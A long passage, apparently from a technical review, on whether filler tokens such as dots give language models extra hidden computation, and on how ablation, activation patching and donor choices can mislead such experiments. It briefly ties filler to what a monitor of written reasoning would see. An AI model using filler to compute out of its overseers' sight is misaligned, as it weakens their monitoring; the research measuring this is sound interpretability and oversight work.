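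Uplift on one task does not reliably carry over to another. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on the equations but only 1.3 on Greenblatt's arithmetic, and the smaller gain could be chance. GPT-4, the one model that seemed to benefit in 2023, showed no uplift on either of Greenblatt's problem sets. Sachan had used different problems, so the earlier gain may be real, but the evidence for it comes from a single benchmark. Some larger models also gain little. Brauer and colleagues found that Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, and did not improve on addition.

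A model can also fail to show uplift because the task is too easy or too hard for it. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the arithmetic without filler. Qwen3.5-397B got 0% of the multiplications right when the prompt contained no solved examples, and no filler changed that. The best tasks for this comparison are ones the model sometimes solves.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps with a task hidden behind the main one. They told the model to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products for which Opus 4.5 replied "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, without reducing its accuracy on the even products. This rule is easy to check, because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, which their last digits show. Filler did not significantly help Opus 4.5 with two harder rules, which involved remainders after division by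 3 and 7. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd products, but its accuracy on the even products fell sharply, as would also happen if a model simply replied "N/A" too often.

### Instructions and placement

An uplift could mean that the model is using the extra positions or that it is reacting to an unusual prompt. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that Opus 4.5 might take the prompt as a sign that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt therefore told the model to expect filler "to give you extra space to process the problem" and then supplied none. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as the 45.2% without any mention of filler. With unexplained filler, accuracy was 50.4%, and when Greenblatt called the filler numbers "distractor tokens", it was 51.1%. These results rule out one generic effect, the wording of the instructions, as the cause of the uplift, at least for this model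 and these problems.

Putting the filler before the question tests for a broader range of generic effects. The prompt length and the answer's position number stay the same, but the model can't work on a question it hasn't read yet. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, accuracy was 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. On arithmetic, it was 45.8%, 44.2% and 52.5%. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from early filler. Together, these results suggest that prompt length and position number explain little of the uplift.

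However, moving the filler also changes what is next to the answer. Dots after the question separate it from the answer and may receive attention that would otherwise go elsewhere. An uplift that requires filler there could still be generic. The multiplication uplift that persisted under Baherwani and colleagues' attention mask may be an example.

### Several kinds of filler

Counting might help with arithmetic because numbers in the prompt prime the model for numbers. Greenblatt tested this by replacing the numbers with dots or with Lorem ipsum, a Latin-like placeholder text. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots, 51% with Lorem ipsum and 51% with counting. Since such different strings work equally well, the content of the filler probably isn't what helps. The result does not distinguish added computation from a generic effect of having *any* text there, which would also be the same for each string.

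Scrambling keeps the tokens but changes their order. On the task that adds a number to one fact, DeepSeek V3 levelled off at around 72% with dots or with numbers or letters in order, and about ten points lower when the numbers or letters were scrambled. Performance therefore depends on more than the number of positions. Perhaps an unpredictable string takes up some of the model's capacity, or perhaps it draws attention away from the question. Either would be a generic harm, separate from whatever causes the gain. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* gives a reason to take such harm seriously. It studied padding, the blank tokens that software adds to make texts equally long and that the model should ignore. When padding did reach the model, even small amounts shifted the internal activations and made smaller models write worse.

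Baherwani and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing seventeen kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, fruits, US states and random characters. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication, the effect of filler depended heavily on whether the prompt contained solved examples. At one filler length, thirteen of the seventeen kinds lowered accuracy without examples, and all seventeen raised it with ten. The ranking also reversed, with random numbers and digits of pi among the most harmful kinds without examples and among the most helpful with them.

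This reversal is hard to explain if each extra position simply provides some extra computation, because the number of positions is the same in both cases but the ranking of the seventeen kinds of filler changes. Added computation could still be part of the explanation if examples teach the model how to use a particular string. But examples might equally teach it to ignore a string that would otherwise hurt its performance, in which case they remove a generic harm.

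### Solved examples and the answer format

Because solved examples have such large effects, they should match the condition being tested. If the test question has fifty dots before the answer, the examples should too, and the comparison without filler should use the same examples with the dots removed. Greenblatt did this, as did Brauer and colleagues. If the dots first appeared in the test question, the model might answer badly because the format was unfamiliar, and the experimenter would mistake this for a harmful effect of the extra positions.

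Matching doesn't always prevent this. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplications with ten examples and no filler. When the filler consisted of animals, fruits, colours or the words of the NATO alphabet, its accuracy fell to about zero, even though the examples contained the same words. The model had switched from short answers to very long ones. The drop was a generic effect on the answer format, so it is almost no evidence of how well the model could multiply. Fibonacci numbers, by contrast, raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

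Filler could also raise accuracy just by keeping answers in the required format, as in the invented example. Reporting how many answers in each condition were in that format would reveal this, as would giving the model the start of the answer, where the software allows it.

The setup used to run a model can affect its score more than the filler does. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on the multiplications when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves and 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That gap is larger than many of the uplifts in the table, so both runs in a comparison need the same setup.

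### Paired questions and discarded answers

All three groups asked the same questions with and without filler. This makes a chance result less likely, because a model gets most questions right or wrong in both conditions, and only the questions whose outcome changes affect the comparison. Greenblatt's six-point gain for Opus 4.5 would arise by chance about four times in ten million. Using the same questions doesn't help determine which of the four explanations is right.

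Researchers need to count changes in both directions, because almost any edit to a prompt will flip some answers each way. When Brauer and colleagues added counting filler to the questions that combine two facts, DeepSeek V3 went from wrong to right on 135 of 1,500 (9%), but many other answers went from right to wrong, so the net uplift was only about three points.

An experimenter who tries many kinds and lengths of filler and reports only the best result will also overstate the uplift. The 30-point gain on the equations is far too large for this to explain, and it appeared at every length of filler. A gain of one or two points for the best of seventeen fillers is much weaker evidence. Choosing the filler on one set of questions and measuring the uplift on another would solve the problem.

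The largest gain in the comparison by Baherwani and colleagues may be inflated by discarded answers. Claude Opus 4.6's arithmetic score appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler. But when told to write out the filler and then answer, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases, against instructions, and the researchers discarded those answers. Models tend to do this on harder problems, so the remaining tenth was probably easier than the full set. The researchers could estimate the size of this bias for Opus 4.5, because its software let them supply the filler and the word "Answer:" themselves. When Opus 4.5 wrote its own filler, it reasoned openly about 61% of the time and scored 67.4% on the remaining problems. When they supplied the text, it almost never reasoned openly and scored 57.0%. They flag the Opus 4.6 result as possibly biased, and it should not count as evidence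 of a 30-point improvement.

Marking answers wrong when the model reasons openly lowers measured accuracy most in the conditions where it does so most often. Greenblatt scored Gemini 3 Pro this way because users can't switch off its reasoning. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, but rose to 68.3% with ten copies of the problem. Greenblatt notes in a later post that Gemini models return reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler than with others, so the fall may show only that the model reasoned openly more often.

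Filler that the model writes itself is worth testing despite these problems, because it is closer to what a monitor would see in practice. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2 trained to reason, to write 25 dots or numbers before solving the equations. Accuracy rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with numbers. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which the model followed the format. In most of the others, it skipped the filler and answered at once. If it did so more often on some kinds of question than others, the figures are biased. However, they are close to the results with supplied filler, which raised accuracy on the same task from 31% to 46%.

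An ablation should then use the same model, task, filler and solved examples as when filler improved performance. All seventeen kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code. On multiplication with ten solved examples, it scored 69.6% without filler and 69.2% with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Overwriting the activations at those numbers might well lower its accuracy, but this wouldn't explain how filler helps, because filler didn't improve accuracy in this setting.

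## Second step: choose what replaces the ablated activations

Most ablations replace the activations they remove, and later positions then read the replacement. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, part of the fall may come from losing the original activations at the dots and part from the replacement. The size of each part depends on the ablation method.

### Deletion and attention masking

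*Deleting* the dots from the prompt provides the baseline for measuring the uplift. It also moves the answer to an earlier position, right next to the question, so accuracy could fall because of that change rather than because of lost computation at the dots.

A deletion that changes almost nothing is easier to interpret. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports one in models trained with Coconut, a method that teaches a model to reason in latent thoughts instead of written steps. Each question offered two answers, as in "Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?" Removing all the latent thoughts changed the predictions of four models by at most 1.0%. The experiment compared the probabilities of the two answers instead of letting the model write freely, so a change in answer format couldn't affect the result. These models evidently didn't need their latent thoughts for this task.

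*Attention masking* keeps the tokens but sets the attention weight A(i, j) to zero for chosen pairs of positions. It tests whether the model needs information to pass directly between those positions. Information may still pass indirectly through other positions, as it can between the question and the dots. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the word "Answer" can attend to the dots and the colon can attend to "Answer", so cutting the dots off from the answer requires masking them from both tokens.

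A mask also redistributes attention. A position's weight is proportional to e^score, where the score comes from comparing its key with the query. Suppose that, for a head at the answer position, one question token has a score of 2 and each of ten dots has a score of −2. The question token gets 85% of the weight and the dots share 15%. Masking the dots raises the question token's weight to 100%, which may partly make up for the loss of the dots.

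### Zeros, averages and noise

*Zero ablation* overwrites activations with zeros to see what happens when a component contributes nothing. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. It isn't even neutral for keys, because a key of zeros gives a score of 0 whatever the query is, and in the example above that is higher than the dots' score of −2. The ten dots would now take 58% of the weight, and the question token's share would fall from 85% to 42%. If the values at the dots are zero too, the head passes on only half as much from the question as before, even though the question token's own key and value are unchanged. Zeroing only the values avoids this problem, but such activations may still never have occurred in training. The same applies to experiments that zero punctuation marks.

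*Mean ablation* replaces an activation with its average over many inputs. For a row of dots, it makes sense to average each position separately, so the seventh dot receives the average of all seventh dots. This average keeps what the seventh dot has in common across questions and removes most of what depends on the question. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model's output depends on question-specific information at the dots. However, the average may be unlike any activation that went into it. If half the questions produce a value of 5 and the other half −5, the average is 0, which no question produces. The average can also retain information the experimenter meant to remove, such as the topic if every question is about chemical elements.

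*Noise ablation* usually replaces an activation h with h + σε, where ε is a random vector and σ sets the amount of noise. This tests how precise the activation needs to be. The sum still contains h, so the model may be able to recover it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that results are highly sensitive to σ. With slightly less noise than in a well-known experiment on factual recall, a model can still give the right answer. A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret unless the experimenter has tried several values of σ.

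Researchers can check whether a result depends on the replacement by trying several. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) overwrote one latent thought at a time and counted how often the final answer changed. They compared zeros, an overall average, a separate average for each step, and three kinds of noise. The steps that mattered most were similar across the six methods, although the weaker and noisier replacements changed fewer answers. This supports their comparisons between steps. It is weaker evidence of how much any one step matters, because the size of the effect varied with the method and, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, zeroing may push activations outside their normal range. None of the six methods inserts an activation from a different question.

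### Resampling and optimal ablation

*Resample ablation* replaces the activations with those from a run on another input, the donor. At a row of dots, each replacement comes from a real run of the model, so it avoids many of the oddities of zeros and averages. But besides removing the right information, it inserts wrong information, such as the donor's numbers for gold and silver.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the original input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because the model treats the input as a different one or because the replacement conflicts with the rest of the run and makes later activations incoherent. Spoofing can push accuracy below the model's accuracy without dots. Suppose the model gets 40% without dots, 70% with them and 20%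 after resampling. Losing the benefit of the dots accounts for 30 points of the fall. The other 20 must come from something else, such as wrong information or the model's reliance on the dots for work it could have done elsewhere.

Li and Janson's method, *optimal ablation*, aims to reduce spoofing as far as possible. It replaces an activation with the same constant a* for every input, and chooses the constant that does the least damage:

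a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, M(X; a) is its prediction when a replaces the activation, L measures how much the two differ, and E is the average over inputs. A constant can't carry information about a particular input, so deletion is complete. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. The loss from a random replacement, for example, is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

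On one language task, most of the loss measured by zero, mean and resample ablation was spoofing. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. Zero ablation would therefore have overstated the typical component's importance about ninefold.

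There is no formula for a*, so the experimenter has to find it by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average activation and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation examples stops falling. For filler, the experimenter could learn one constant for each dot and layer, then test these constants on new questions. As with resampling, accuracy that stayed at 70% would point to a generic effect. But a learned constant could also help the model in ways that ordinary dots don't, for example by acting like an instruction, and this would hide part of the drop in accuracy. The constant may also be unlike anything the model normally produces, even though it does the least damage on average.

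### The dose of an ablation

The same replacement can also have very different effects on different questions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain this with a scale for a single activation. They gave four models pairs of statements that differed in one detail, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. Let a(x) be the activation on one statement and a(x′) the activation on its partner. The midpoint and the contrast are

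m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner statement's value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, where it signals neither answer. Doses below −1 produce a stronger signal for the opposite answer than the partner statement does.

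Suppose a(x) = 4 and a(x′) = −2. Then m = 1 and Δ = −6, and zero ablation has a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3. The experimenter may have wanted to remove the signal, but has gone past neutral towards the opposite answer. Other pairs give very different doses:

| a(x) | a(x′) | m | Δ | Dose of zero ablation | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1 | −6 | −1/3 | Weakly favours the opposite answer |
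| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −3 | Favours the opposite answer three times as strongly as the partner does |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1.5 | Favours the original answer more strongly than before |

In the last row, zero ablation strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove. If accuracy doesn't fall, that may not show whether the model needs the activation.

Mean ablation does better on average, because its average dose is about zero when there are equal numbers of true and false statements. But the formula divides by Δ, so a pair with a small contrast can receive a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set of statements picks a donor with the same verdict about half the time, which gives a dose near +1 and changes little. The other donors have the opposite verdict and give a dose near −1. An average over many resampled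 runs therefore mixes runs that barely changed with complete swaps.

The scale works best for one number and two possible answers. A dot has thousands of numbers at each layer, and the element questions have many possible answers. With more than two answers, Ahmad and colleagues note, the dose depends on which later component reads the activation. For a matched pair of questions, an experimenter could still choose a direction in activation space that separates them and calculate the dose along it. It would then be possible to apply doses of ½, 0, −½ and −1 deliberately and see whether the answer changes gradually. (Ahmad and colleagues also use the scale to argue that components which seem to compensate for an ablation are responding in proportion to its dose.)

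### Choosing the donor

A transplant puts activations from a donor prompt into the model's run on a target prompt, so it tests only for differences between the two. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the target is "The Colosseum is in". Transplanting activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while using an Italian version of the target shows where it handles the language. Components that treat the donor and target alike won't show up, even if the model needs them.

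For dots, the most useful control is a donor prompt with the same content in different words. The donor for the tungsten question could ask how many protons an atom of tungsten and an atom of carbon have in total, which keeps the numbers 74, 6 and 80. If transplanting its activations harms performance as much as transplanting those from the gold and silver prompt, the gold and silver result is poor evidence that the model needs those particular numbers at the dots.

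Suppose accuracy is 70% with intact dots, 60% with dots from the reworded question and 20% with dots from the question about gold and silver. The first 10-point drop is roughly the harm done by using activations from another question when their content is right. The further 40-point drop comes from the change in content. This division is approximate, because a mismatch between the dots and the question may itself disturb the model.

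Other donors for the tungsten question test other possibilities:

| Donor question | What it shares with the target | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The identical question | Everything | A fault in the software, or rounding differences |
| Total protons in a tungsten atom and a carbon atom | Elements, atomic numbers and sum | Foreign activations do harm, or the dots hold details of the wording |
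| Rhenium plus boron (75 + 5) | Sum only | The model combined numbers from different sources |
| Gold plus carbon (79 + 6) | One element | The dots hold something about the first element |
| Gold plus silver (79 + 47) | Type of question | The dots hold something specific to the question |

The rhenium donor has the same answer as the target, 80, so the model's answer should stay the same whether the dots hold only the sum or both of the numbers being added. An answer of 79 (74 + 5) or 81 (75 + 6) would suggest that the model took one number from the dots and the other from the original question.

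Same-value donors can also help separate a stored name from a retrieved fact. One example question that Brauer and colleagues give the model asks for the age at which Elizabeth I died plus 40. Elizabeth died at 69, and thulium has the atomic number 69, so "What is the atomic number of thulium plus 40?" has the same intermediate value and the same answer. Exchanging the dots' activations between the two questions should have little effect if they hold the number 69. If they hold a name, the answer position may receive "Elizabeth I" from the dots while the question asks about an atomic number, and accuracy should fall.

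When Brauer and colleagues transplanted dots between element questions, they kept one element the same in donor and target and varied the other. Dots that encode the shared element then hold nearly the same information in both runs, so transplanting them changes almost nothing. This makes it easier to attribute a change in the answer to the element that differs.

A same-content donor would be especially useful when a transplant changes answers without producing the donor's answer. On the systems of equations, Brauer and colleagues' transplants changed DeepSeek V3's answer in 34.7% of pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%. The other changes, about 28% of pairs, might come from a mixture of the two sets of numbers or from disturbance. Disturbance would be the likelier explanation if dots from a reworded system with the same values also changed around 28% of answers, while a mixture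 would be likelier if they changed only 2%.

The donor and target prompts should have the same number of tokens before each dot. Otherwise, the activations at a dot come from a different position, and the transplant changes position as well as content. The model should also answer the donor question correctly when run normally. If it doesn't, the dots may hold the wrong number, and the experimenter can't tell what answer the transplant should produce.

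Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, list another control that matches the size of the change. For dots, the experimenter would measure how far the gold and silver transplant moves each activation, then move it the same distance in a random direction. This tests whether any change of that size does harm. It is weaker than the same-content control because most random directions may have little effect on later layers, so a harmless random change wouldn't show that all foreign activations are harmless.

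### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

The experimenter also has to decide which run receives the copied activations. Suppose the clean question is about tungsten and carbon and the corrupted one is about gold and silver. Copying the activations at the dots from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean activations are *necessary* for the answer 80. Copying the clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests noising and denoising, although neither involves random noise here, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

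Suppose one dot holds 74, another holds 6, and the model adds them at the answer position to get 80. Corrupting either dot in the clean run makes the answer wrong, so this test identifies both dots. Restoring one dot at a time in the corrupted run identifies neither, because the answer stays wrong until both are restored. For example, if only 74 is restored, the model adds it to the corrupted run's 47 and gets 121.

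The reverse happens when the same information is stored twice. If two dots both hold 80 and the answer position needs only one of them, corrupting one dot has no effect because the other still supplies the value. Restoring either dot in the corrupted run could be enough to recover the answer. An experimenter who only corrupts clean runs, one dot at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither dot matters.

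Restoring an activation also restores the results of the earlier computation that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", although the head was also necessary. Similarly, if restoring the activations at the dots produces 80, the model may still have done the lookups elsewhere, for example by retrieving 74 at the word "tungsten" and copying it to the dots.

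### Activations outside their normal range

All these methods can put the model into a state that no input would produce, even when every part of the replacement is real. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and its natural values fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Similarly, transplanting half the dots can produce a row that no question would produce, even though each dot comes from a real run.

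Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common methods of intervening on neural networks, but not every shift does harm. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call a shift *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The intervention may then produce the expected answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example in which an edit produced the predicted change in the answer by linking a signal that the model normally ignores to a direction that affects the output but is normally inactive.

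One check is to measure how far the replacement activation is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI outputs, flags an activation when its distance from the average, scaled by how much activations normally vary in each direction, exceeds 2. It then classes the shift as pernicious if the effect on the output is at least a tenth of the original difference under study, and as harmless otherwise. But removing something the model depends on also has a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish a misleading result from a genuine one.

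Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such distance measures on four language models in which they had planted extra pathways. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off and repeat an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

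They then checked how well each measure identified the successes that depended on a planted pathway. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a task in which the models chose between "he" and "she", two distance measures scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46, because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Scores for the kind of distance that *reward-lens* uses ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks. An activation that looks normal is therefore not necessarily a safe replacement.

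Liu and Chen had more success by examining what happened after the intervention. Their method repeats the intervention while holding later neurons within the range they show in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the preference for the chosen answer disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

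Liu and Chen also applied the method to models without planted pathways. When they copied the complete activation at a position from a real run, none of the successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. When they instead edited along a direction that an optimiser found outside the main directions of variation, about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B depended on neurons outside that range. For dots, this favours copying complete activations over editing along a learned direction. But the evidence is indirect, because they replaced activations at one position and one layer, while a filler transplant can replace the keys and values of a hundred dots at every layer. Their method also can't detect unusual pathways that run through attention, and the answer position reads the dots through attention.

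## When ablation does damage: information that was only passing through

Transplanting complete activations from a well-chosen donor avoids most of the harm that zeros and edited vectors can do. If accuracy still falls, the model probably used information at the ablated positions, but it may have produced that information elsewhere and only passed it through those positions. Punctuation is a good test case because a comma means little by itself, yet ablating commas can do a lot of damage.

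### Sentiment at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models track whether a text is positive or negative. In one task, the open-weight model Pythia-2.8B read that one person hates parties, another loves them, and both were invited to a gala. It then had to complete a sentence such as "John feels very" with "nervous" or "excited".

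The researchers took value vectors from a prompt with the preferences reversed and copied them into chosen positions. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't stop attending to the altered commas. Changing whole phrases such as "John hates parties," including their commas, shrank the gap between the scores of the right and wrong words by 75%. Changing only the words before the commas shrank it by 38%, and changing only the commas shrank it by 37%. About half of the information about John's feelings therefore reached the end of the prompt through a comma, although it came from the word "hates".

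Tigges and colleagues traced the route in more detail in GPT-2 small as it completed short film reviews. Some attention heads read the emotional adjective and verb and wrote the sentiment at a later, neutral word, "movie". Other heads, at the end of the prompt, read the sentiment both from "movie" and directly from the adjective and verb. The model thus seems to store the sentiment at "movie" while it also remains available at the original words.

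The effect also appeared in real film reviews. The researchers chose reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they removed the direction in activation space that represents sentiment at every token, accuracy fell to 62%. Removing random directions at every token had almost no effect. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it to 81%, so most of what the commas contributed to this task was probably sentiment.

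The model relied more on punctuation as distance increased. In the party stories, changing the full stops had 0.29 times as much effect as changing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15. A long row of dots also puts distance between a question and its answer, so it might make a model rely more on stored copies without changing where it computes.

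### Facts at full stops

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, asked whether punctuation plays a similar role in logical reasoning. Each prompt contained facts, rules and a question, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They fine-tuned three small models to answer true, false or unknown: GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each then answered at least 93% of the questions correctly.

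They then zeroed activations in one layer at a time. They zeroed only the full stops and the question mark to test whether punctuation was necessary, and zeroed everything else to test whether it was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of DeepSeek's twenty-four, and in none of Gemma's.

A fall in accuracy after ablation can be misleading evidence that GPT-2 reasons at its punctuation marks. In layer 4, GPT-2 did well when only the question mark was left intact, but badly when only the full stops were zeroed. The second run had everything the first run had, plus all the words, so missing information can't explain why it did worse.

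Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they zeroed the full stops, kept the question mark, and restored some of the remaining tokens. Accuracy was high when they restored one in fifteen and fell as they restored more. The full stops were "necessary" in this layer only because the model performed badly on a mixture of zeros and ordinary activations, which fits the earlier point that zeros are a harsh replacement.

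Swapping activations between prompts gives better evidence about what the activations contain. Suppose one prompt begins "Dave is nice." and another begins "Ben is purple." The experimenter copies activations from the second prompt into the first and asks, "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers as it would for the second prompt, the copied activations carried the fact. Chauhan and colleagues ran this test separately on the words of the first sentence and on its full stop.

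In all three models, swapping the words had a strong effect in early layers and a much weaker one in later layers. In GPT-2, swapping the full stop had its greatest effect in layer 4, by which point the effect of swapping the words had dropped. DeepSeek showed the same pattern more abruptly. Swapping its first full stop produced the second prompt's answer in just over 20% of cases in the earliest layers, about 60% at layer 4, and about 20% again after that. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had a negligible effect.

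The table puts the swaps in GPT-2 together with the zeroing results. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Layers | Result in GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Zeroing only the full stops lowers accuracy sharply |
| 4 | Swapping the first full stop has its greatest effect, while the effect of swapping the first sentence has dropped |
| 7 | Keeping only the full stops gives high accuracy |
| 4 and 7–11 | Keeping only the question mark gives high accuracy |

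A swap in one layer affects only the information taken from that position afterwards. Swapping "Ben is purple" into the words therefore stops working once information from the original words has reached later positions. The natural interpretation is that the fact moves from the words to the full stop in the first few layers. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that it then moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7.

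The evidence for this last move is weaker. It comes from zeroing, since they report no swaps at the question mark. A single transfer in layer 7 also doesn't explain why the question mark alone was already enough in layer 4. And in the example prompts the question mark comes last. If GPT-2 gives its answer from that position, zeroing it in a late layer destroys the answer wherever the reasoning happened. (DeepSeek and Gemma don't fit this explanation so well, because punctuation in their last layers was sufficient but not necessary.)

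### Why this fits storage

The first full stop can't hold the answer, because it comes before both the rules and the question, and a decoder-only model processes each token without access to later ones. In the swap experiment, the model also needs no rule to answer "Is Ben purple?", because the first sentence of the other prompt states that he is. The full stop only needs to hold that fact in some form, and the model can produce the answer at a later token.

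Later full stops could hold more than the first one. After "Harry is tall. Tall people are round." the model has enough information to conclude that Harry is round before it reaches the question. Li's experiments with order cancellations, described earlier, suggest that models do sometimes draw conclusions at punctuation. Swapping the first full stop can't show whether GPT-2 draws a conclusion at the second. A better test would swap in the second full stop from a prompt with the same fact but a different rule, such as "Tall people are kind", and ask whether Harry is kind. Even if the model answered yes, the full stop might hold only a copy of the rule rather than the conclusion.

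The experiments also don't show what would have happened if the full stops had never been there. GPT-2 might have stored the facts at the last word of each sentence and answered equally well. Chauhan and colleagues speculate that Gemma relies less on punctuation because it has a longer context window than GPT-2 or because its training included distillation from another model. But the three models also differ in size and architecture, so we can't tell the cause by comparing them.

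### Deleting punctuation from the prompt

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach and deleted tokens from the text. It first measured how much each token's activations reveal about the text before it, by training a copy of the model to reconstruct that text from a single token. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" worked best, and nouns worked worst. This shows that information about the earlier text is present at punctuation and determiners, but not that the model uses it.

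They then removed punctuation or stopwords (common words such as "the" and "and") from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides facts in long stretches of irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy for two of the four models they tested.

| Model and benchmark | Original | No punctuation | No stopwords | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 43.0% | 41.9% | 36.5% | 35.1% |
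| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 42.3% | 41.1% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, BABILong | 38.8% | 35.9% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B, BABILong | 37.3% | 32.2% | 32.4% | 31.4% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store important context in these tokens, but the scores are weak evidence for this. If the tokens only stored context, deleting them should not lower the scores, because the model could still use the original words, as with the dots in the invented example. Deleting tokens also makes the text harder to understand and less like the model's training data. Stopwords carry grammar, which may be why removing them from MMLU lowered scores by several points, while removing punctuation lowered them by only about one.

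The researchers tried to preserve the meaning by asking GPT-4o to delete only tokens it judged safe to remove. Accuracy still fell in every case. On BABILong, Mistral-7B scored 31.2% after this selective editing, slightly below its score with all stopwords and punctuation removed. The editing may have introduced other problems, so the result can't show whether accuracy fell because the model lost storage positions or because the text became less readable.

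### Padding that holds part of a picture

Image generators provide a cleaner case, because padding tokens have no meaning for ablation to remove. In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into activations, and a diffusion model uses these to produce the image over many steps. Unlike most language models, these systems don't mask the padding that extends each prompt to a fixed length.

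*Padding Tone* (2025) tested six such models by replacing activations with "clean" padding, taken from a run on a prompt that contained only padding. This replacement is well matched because it comes from a real run, like a resampled activation, but doesn't insert a different picture's content. Replacing the padding shows what the image loses without it, and replacing the words shows what the padding can produce alone.

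The results depended on how the models were built and trained:

- In Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, the padding made almost no difference. Their developers had kept the text encoder fixed while training the image generator, so the encoder had never learned to put useful information there.
- In LDM and a model that adapts the language model LLaMA, training had changed the text encoder, and the padding carried meaning. With the LLaMA-based model, images made from the padding alone matched the prompt better than images made from the words alone.
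- In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the padding held little when it left the text encoder but gained information during image generation. Both models let text and image activations update each other at every step, whereas in Stable Diffusion 2 and XL the text activations stay fixed.

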